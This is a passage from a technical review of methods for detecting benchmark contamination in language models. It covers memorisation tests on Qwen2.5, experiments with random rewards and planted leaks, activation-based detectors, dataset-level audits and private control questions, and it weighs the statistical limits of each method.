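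Estimating how much of a benchmark leaked takes far more data than detecting a leak. Shihab and colleagues also derived a lower limit for the leaked share that holds for any distribution of scores. With 512 audited items, the limit was zero in all six audits where they tried it, even when there was a leak. They estimate that an auditor would need between 3,500 and 79,000 items in each group to confirm a leak of 10% to 20%.

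## Do the results hold for models whose earlier training is unknown?

RL-MIA's labels cover only reinforcement learning, the last stage of training. A public benchmark problem labeled clean may still have leaked into the model's pretraining data.

### GSM8K and leaks at two stages

Tao and colleagues studied this case with GSM8K and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. After they injected half of the test set, Self-Critique's AUC on the whole test set was only 0.59.

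They suspected that memories from pretraining were hiding the trace of reinforcement learning. To test this, they gave each problem a perplexity-based score as a proxy for how likely it was to have leaked in pretraining. They then kept only the problems with the lowest scores and, for comparison, random subsets of the same size:

| Share of problems kept | AUC, lowest proxy scores | AUC, random subset |
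|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 90% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| 30% | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.54 |

A tenth of the test set is about 132 problems. If half of them leaked, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives 95% intervals for the AUC of about 0.82 to 0.94 for the selected tenth and 0.44 to 0.64 for the random one, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Perplexity alone can't have separated the leaked problems from the clean ones, because its AUC never exceeded 0.56.

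The explanation is less certain than the numbers, because nobody checked that the proxy measures leakage in pretraining. Perplexity also depends on how hard, long or unusual a problem is, so the selected tenth may consist mostly of problems that the model solves only on some attempts. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that leaks of such problems were by far the easiest to detect, so this selection would raise Self-Critique's AUC even if GSM8K had never leaked into pretraining. Reporting how often the model solved the problems in each subset before reinforcement learning would help rule this out.

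The direction of the score is also unclear. Low perplexity normally suggests that a model has seen a text, yet Tao and colleagues treat the problems with the lowest "PPL score" as the least exposed. They may have reversed the sign, so that a higher score means a leak is more likely. If they didn't, they kept the problems most likely to have leaked in pretraining, and the result contradicts their explanation. They also don't specify whether they measured perplexity on the question or on the model's answer, or whether they measured it before or after reinforcement learning.

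The filter needs no labels, so an auditor might not care why it works, but so far it has worked on only one benchmark and one very small model. A direct test would start with new problems, put a random half of them into continued pretraining, and then put a random half of both the included and the excluded problems into reinforcement learning. Researchers would then know which problems had leaked at each stage and wouldn't need a proxy.

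### What had Qwen2.5 already seen?

There is better evidence of a pretraining leak than perplexity. Wu and colleagues, in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, showed models the first 60% of a benchmark problem and counted how often they wrote the remaining 40% word for word:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (school competition problems) | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
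| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Llama's low scores show that the endings are hard to guess. Qwen's failure on LiveMathBench, which is too recent to be in its training data, shows that it isn't simply good at finishing mathematics problems. These comparisons leave little doubt that Qwen2.5 had seen much of MATH-500. Given the same 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of MATH-500 questions correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama.

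Cutting the problems at 60% matters because, when the models saw 80% of each problem, all three completed between 10% and 17% of the AIME 2025 problems, which none of them can have seen in training. This may be because AIME problems often end with a stock request such as "Find m + n".

In the AIME 2024 row, Qwen2.5-7B, the base version of RL-MIA's main model, completed 4 of the 30 problems word for word, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 6. So at least part of AIME 2024 had leaked into pretraining, as Tao and colleagues suspected. The small number of completions may explain why Self-Critique did no worse on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025. If the models had memorised only a few of the problems, the other 24 or so would largely determine the AUC. But the models may have known other problems less exactly, which this test would miss.

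### RandomCalculation and the random rewards

Wu and colleagues used this evidence to explain why random rewards can improve Qwen2.5's benchmark scores. They reproduced the effect on MATH-500 with a reward that was 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever the answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved noticeably, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained little or got worse. Much of Qwen's gain offset a loss caused by the prompt format. The base model scores higher on MATH-500 without the official chat template, and training with the template largely closed that gap.

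Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so the ability must already have been in the model. The model could have memorized the benchmark or had real mathematical skill that almost any further training brings out. Both explanations predict a gain on MATH-500, so no experiment on MATH-500 alone could distinguish them.

New problems can separate skill from memory, because only skill should help on them. Wu and colleagues wrote a program called RandomCalculation that generates arithmetic expressions that take 1 to 20 steps to evaluate, using whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of a fixed length, either 5 or 10 steps, and tested it on 300 others. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and ended up scoring higher than the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards made training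 unstable and produced small gains at most. Inverted rewards, which favoured wrong answers, made performance collapse.

Wu and colleagues concluded from the synthetic problems that random rewards had mostly helped Qwen to retrieve memorised answers. Without those problems, the natural conclusion would have been that reinforcement learning hardly needs correct rewards.

They also propose a mechanism. GRPO limits how far an update can move a token's probability, in their example to within 20% of its previous value. A token with a probability of 0.5 can move to between 0.4 and 0.6, and random rewards have no overall effect on it. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1. Only the lower limit applies, so random rewards raise the token's probability on balance. Memorised answers consist largely of such high-probability tokens.

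The control isn't perfect, because the reward changed along with the problems. A model almost never gets a long decimal exactly right, so Wu and colleagues replaced the usual all-or-nothing reward with

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where a is the model's answer, b is the correct one and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 8,586 and the model gives 8,590, the reward is about 0.5, whereas the usual reward would be 0. Long arithmetic also differs from competition mathematics, and random rewards might bring out a skill that helps only with the latter. Newly written competition problems with the original reward would be a closer control. Still, the completion test gives independent evidence of memorisation, so contamination remains the best explanation for most of the effect.

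The same mechanism could affect detectors that look for narrowed answers. If reinforcement learning strengthens an answer that the model memorised in pretraining, Self-Critique or Min-kNN Distance may flag the problem even though it was never in the reinforcement learning data. The benchmark would be contaminated, but the auditor would attribute the contamination to reinforcement learning instead of pretraining.

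### How a pretraining leak can fade and return

Researchers had to infer the pretraining leak in Qwen2.5, but in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) introduced one deliberately. They continued pretraining four small models (Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion) on 25 billion tokens of text. In one version of each model, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets, while the other version had none. They then trained both versions with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO on the benchmarks' official training sets, without any test items.

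The gap in test accuracy between the contaminated and clean versions changed at each stage:

1. It jumped when the model met the test items, especially on MBPP.
2. By the end of the 25 billion tokens it had shrunk to almost nothing.
3. After clean fine-tuning or clean GRPO it opened again, to more than 2 percentage points in almost every case and up to 4.

An audit at the end of pretraining would therefore have shown no inflated score, although the model still retained something from the test items. Fine-tuning usually brought back a larger gap than GRPO did. Only the smallest Qwen model showed a larger gap after GRPO.

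These gaps are small for the size of the test. On GSM8K, the authors' formula gives a 95% margin of about 3.8 points for a model that solves half of the problems, so a gap of 2 to 4 points in a single model could easily be chance. The margin is probably too wide because the formula treats the two versions' scores as independent, though both versions answer the same problems. But the formula leaves out variation between training runs. The result is supported mainly by the gap reappearing across models and on both benchmarks.

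Kocyigit and Yildirim also tested the models on GSMPlus and HumanEval, which they treat as uncontaminated counterparts to GSM8K and MBPP. After fine-tuning, the contaminated version had no additional advantage on these tests. After GRPO, it had an additional advantage, but a smaller one than on the leaked benchmarks. They suggest that GRPO turns part of the leak into general skill. The HumanEval result is better evidence for this than the GSMPlus result, because GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K problems. A model that has memorised a GSM8K problem may do better on an edited version without gaining any general skill.

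The "clean" starting models may also be contaminated. If Qwen2.5's original pretraining data already included GSM8K, both versions were trained on it, and the experiment measures the effect of five additional copies. That effect could be smaller than the effect of a first leak.

Further training doesn't always restore the effect of a leak. In experiments on code models, *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2025) found that fine-tuning GPT-2 on up to 100,000 examples for 50 passes removed the effect of an earlier leak. With 500 examples and fewer than five passes, or with no fine-tuning, the inflated scores remained. A long, varied post-training stage may therefore hide a leak that a short one would reveal, and outsiders seldom know which kind a released model went through.

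### Released models with published training data

Some developers publish their reinforcement learning data, so researchers can test a detector on a finished model without retraining the model. Gwak and colleagues tested LaRA, their detector based on internal activations, on three models with 7 billion parameters: Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, LIMR and Olmo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Math. For each model, the leaked items were 30 problems from its own reinforcement learning data. For all three, the clean items were the 30 problems of AIME 2026, which came out after the models' training data.

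LaRA compares each question with similar questions written by another language model, using three measures:

- **Representation shift magnitude** is how far the model's activations move when someone blanks out key information in the question. A large shift, relative to the similar questions, points to a leak.
- **Directional collapse** is how closely the direction of that shift matches the average direction for the similar questions. LaRA treats a closer match as evidence of a leak.
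- **The representation stability index** is how much the activations vary when someone rewords the blanked question. Low variation points to a leak.

The final score averages the three over all layers of the model, after adjusting each for its usual range on clean items. The AUCs on the released models were:

| Model | LaRA | Self-Critique | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMR | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
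| Eurus | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Olmo | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

With 30 items in each group, the 95% interval for LIMR's 0.80 is about 0.69 to 0.91, so LaRA clearly separates the two groups. But the groups differ in source and date as well as in training. Gwak and colleagues restricted the leaked items to olympiad-level problems to match the difficulty of AIME, but their results suggest that the leaked items were still easier. LIMR and Eurus both descend from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Before the reinforcement learning that LaRA is supposed to detect, that model solved 6 of LIMR's 30 leaked problems within five attempts and none of the AIME 2026 problems. On Eurus's set, it solved 8 leaked problems and one clean one. One printed example of a leaked item is to find the percentage by which a price of $8.50 exceeds one of $5.50, which is far below AIME level.

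The leaked problems may also have been in the pretraining data. Some come from older AMC and AIME papers, and Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 42% of AMC problems from memory. It can't have memorised AIME 2026. LaRA may therefore be detecting what Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned in pretraining, not what LIMR learned in reinforcement learning. Perplexity's AUC of 0.73 is consistent with this explanation, since perplexity mostly fails on RL-MIA. The near-chance result for Olmo, which doesn't descend from Qwen, is also consistent with it, but a detector that doesn't work on Olmo would give the same result.

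The best evidence for LaRA comes from RL-MIA's logic puzzles, where its AUC was about 0.8 on LIMR and between 0.62 and 0.72 on Eurus. If the puzzles match, LaRA can detect a leak that the researchers planted. The 0.80 on the released LIMR may still have a different cause. Running LaRA on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same 60 mathematics problems would settle much of this. If the AUC were again about 0.80, reinforcement learning couldn't be the explanation.

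The released models that Zhang, Yue and colleagues used to test Min-kNN Distance have the same problem. Researchers can identify leaked items from published training data, but they can't get matching clean items from it.

### Audits of whole benchmarks

Combining evidence from many items should make a leak easier to find. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three such methods on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

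**LLM Dataset Inference** computes several likelihood-based scores for the suspect dataset and for a comparison set the model has never seen. It then tests whether the suspect set looks more like training data. The result is informative only if the two sets are otherwise alike.

**Post-Hoc Dataset Inference** covers cases where no such comparison set exists. A second language model continues real texts from the dataset, and the continuations serve as the unseen set. The method then checks whether the text and the suspect model's scores together distinguish real from artificial text better than the text alone.

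**CoDeC** puts another item from the same dataset before each item it tests. The extra item usually raises the model's confidence on unfamiliar data but often lowers it on familiar data. The score is the share of items on which confidence falls. Zarzecki and colleagues count a dataset as contaminated above 80% and clean below 60%, and treat scores in between as inconclusive.

They counted an inconclusive result as a failure. Adding up their results by method gives:

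| Correct results | LLM Dataset Inference | Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | CoDeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia on parts of the Pile | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| OLMo 2 on three benchmarks | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 |
| Medical models | 18 of 28 | Not tested | 11 of 28 |
| Polish models | 47 of 66 | Not tested | 35 of 66 |

In total, 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct. The OLMo 2 row is the most informative for benchmark audits. OLMo 2 was trained on the GSM8K training split, but not on the GSM8K test split or on either split of MMLU (general knowledge) or DROP (questions about paragraphs). Testing these six splits on three model sizes gives 18 audits, and the correct result in 15 of them is "not trained on". Always answering "not trained on" would be correct more often than either LLM Dataset Inference or CoDeC. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference did well on these audits mainly because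 it flagged almost nothing.

LLM Dataset Inference flagged every training split at every model size, including those of MMLU and DROP, which OLMo 2 had never seen. It compared each training split with the same benchmark's test split, and Zarzecki and colleagues think the two differ in difficulty, style or construction. On the Pile, where the official split is closer to random, the same method got 28 of 32 right.

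Post-Hoc Dataset Inference failed on the Pile because its artificial text was too easy to recognise. When the generator was trained on only 2,000 texts, a classifier that did not use the suspect model could tell the generated text from real text with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.90. Training the generator on nearly all the available text lowered those AUCs to between 0.51 and 0.57 and raised the number of correct results from 12 to 23 of 32. Few benchmarks contain enough text to train such a generator.

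In an earlier test, CoDeC had told seen datasets from unseen ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.9% (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026, *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*). But the seen datasets were parts of pretraining collections and the unseen ones were published later, so the two groups differed in source and date. When Zarzecki and colleagues ran CoDeC on the training and test parts of the same collection, it flagged both.

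CoDeC may be measuring a real effect that is broader than item-level leakage. Zawalski and colleagues found that after they fine-tuned a model on some MMLU questions, CoDeC also gave high scores to MMLU questions the model hadn't seen. They regard this sensitivity to related data as an advantage, since a model can improve on a benchmark by learning its style. But CoDeC could then fail to distinguish a model trained on the official training set, which is normal practice, from one trained on the test set.

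Zarzecki and colleagues also audited models whose training data are secret. LLM Dataset Inference flagged the GSM8K training split for every model family except Gemma 3, and they infer that Google probably didn't train Gemma 3 on it. That inference is weak because the method missed known training data in several of their other experiments. The flags against the other families are also weak evidence, because the method flagged OLMo 2 for data it had never seen.

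None of these methods targets RLVR, so the results don't show that Self-Critique or Min-kNN Distance would fail in the same way.

### How far are the testbeds from practice?

Even a fair testbed may differ from a real leak in ways that make detection easier or harder.

One difference is that testbeds control how often each leaked item is repeated. RL-MIA includes each one two to four times, and Kocyigit and Yildirim planted five copies. Outsiders can't count the copies in a secret training set, and the number can reverse an effect. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports an experiment that put copies of the MATH test set into pretraining and later fine-tuned the models on the MATH training set. Fine-tuning lowered the loss on the test set when there were fewer than about ten copies but raised it when there were more, perhaps because the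 new training disturbed memorised solutions. A likelihood detector calibrated on lightly contaminated models could therefore mislead an auditor about a heavily contaminated one.

It is harder to extrapolate to larger models. RL-MIA's models have at most 8 billion parameters, and the largest models in the other tests have 27 to 32 billion, which is small compared with leading commercial systems. Tao and colleagues expect their method's principle to carry over, but acknowledge that nobody yet understands how answers narrow at much larger scales. Kocyigit and Yildirim found no single trend with size. The leak raised scores more on GSM8K than on GSMPlus, and this difference grew with model size after fine-tuning but shrank with size after GRPO. If larger models turn leaked items into general skill, the leak will be harder to detect from any one item. But these results come from four models with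 at most 4 billion parameters.

Real leaks are also often reworded, whereas RL-MIA injects the test items themselves. In the experiment by Shihab and colleagues, paraphrased copies seemed to leave a weaker trace than exact ones. Min-kNN Distance worked well on reworded questions, but only on a model that had trained on the original wording. A second training run in which every injected item is a paraphrase of the benchmark problem would be a useful addition to RL-MIA.

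RL-MIA covers only mathematics and logic, but leaks during RLVR will often be in those subjects, because RLVR needs answers that a program can check. Code is the main omission, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge. Leaks in other subjects are more likely to come from pretraining or fine-tuning, and results from mathematics may not apply to them. LLM Dataset Inference detected GSM8K's training split in OLMo 2, but missed the training split of MedQA-USMLE, a set of medical exam questions, in all seven medical models.

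### Private control items

When researchers can't control a model's training, they can still control some of the test items. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) build an audit around questions that have never been public. The audit requires only a record of which answers were correct, so it can work on closed models.

Each sampled benchmark question has two new rewrites, with different wording but the same numbers and answer. The public-form advantage is the model's accuracy on the original wording minus its average accuracy on the rewrites. If a model solves 82% of the originals and 80% of the rewrites, the advantage is 2 percentage points.

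An advantage may only mean that the rewrites are slightly harder or less natural. To measure this, Opoku and Banahene wrote 60 private arithmetic problems and 40 private science questions, each with a first version in the style of the benchmark and two rewrites. No model can have seen any of them, so a difference between the versions can't come from a leak. The audit subtracts this control gap from the public-form advantage. Because rewriting may affect the benchmark and the private items differently, it also allows for a mismatch of up to ρ. The resulting interval for the effect of exposure is

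from L_public − U_control − ρ to U_public − L_control + ρ

where L and U are the lower and upper ends of the intervals for the two gaps.

For Phi-3-mini on GSM8K, the public-form advantage was 1.8 ± 3.5 points and the control gap was 0.8 ± 4.9 points. With ρ at 2 points, the exposure effect lies between about −9 and +11 points. The planned analysis used stricter intervals for each part, so its range is wider. Much of the uncertainty comes from the small control set. Opoku and Banahene estimate that 200 private questions would roughly halve the width of the range.

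Their audit of five open models on 200 GSM8K and 200 science questions found no advantage that met their criteria for exposure. This is weak evidence that the models are clean, because the criteria are so strict that the audit would detect a true ten-point advantage only 5% to 11% of the time.

In a second experiment, Opoku and Banahene fine-tuned four models on the public wording of 100 audited questions, using four random seeds for each model. Compared with questions that hadn't leaked, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on rewrites the models had never seen. An audit that compares originals with rewrites measures only the 6-point difference, so it misses an estimated 76% of the effect, with an interval of 50% to 113%. If the same share applied to a released model, an audit that limited the gap between originals and rewrites to 5 points would still allow a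 total inflation of about 20 points. The share could be higher after RLVR, which never trains the model to reproduce the question.

The private questions are still useful for revealing false alarms. When the models answered the private science questions by writing a letter, two of the five did 8.8 points better on the first versions than on the rewrites. On public questions, an auditor could easily have taken such a gap for contamination. The gap didn't appear when the researchers scored the options by their probabilities, so a control set has to go through exactly the same procedure as the benchmark.

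Auditors could also use private items of the right type and difficulty to set a fair cut-off for a detector such as Self-Critique. But these items are all clean, so they can't be used to estimate how many real leaks the detector misses. That still requires a deliberately contaminated model, and the estimate is reliable only to the extent that this model resembles the one being audited.
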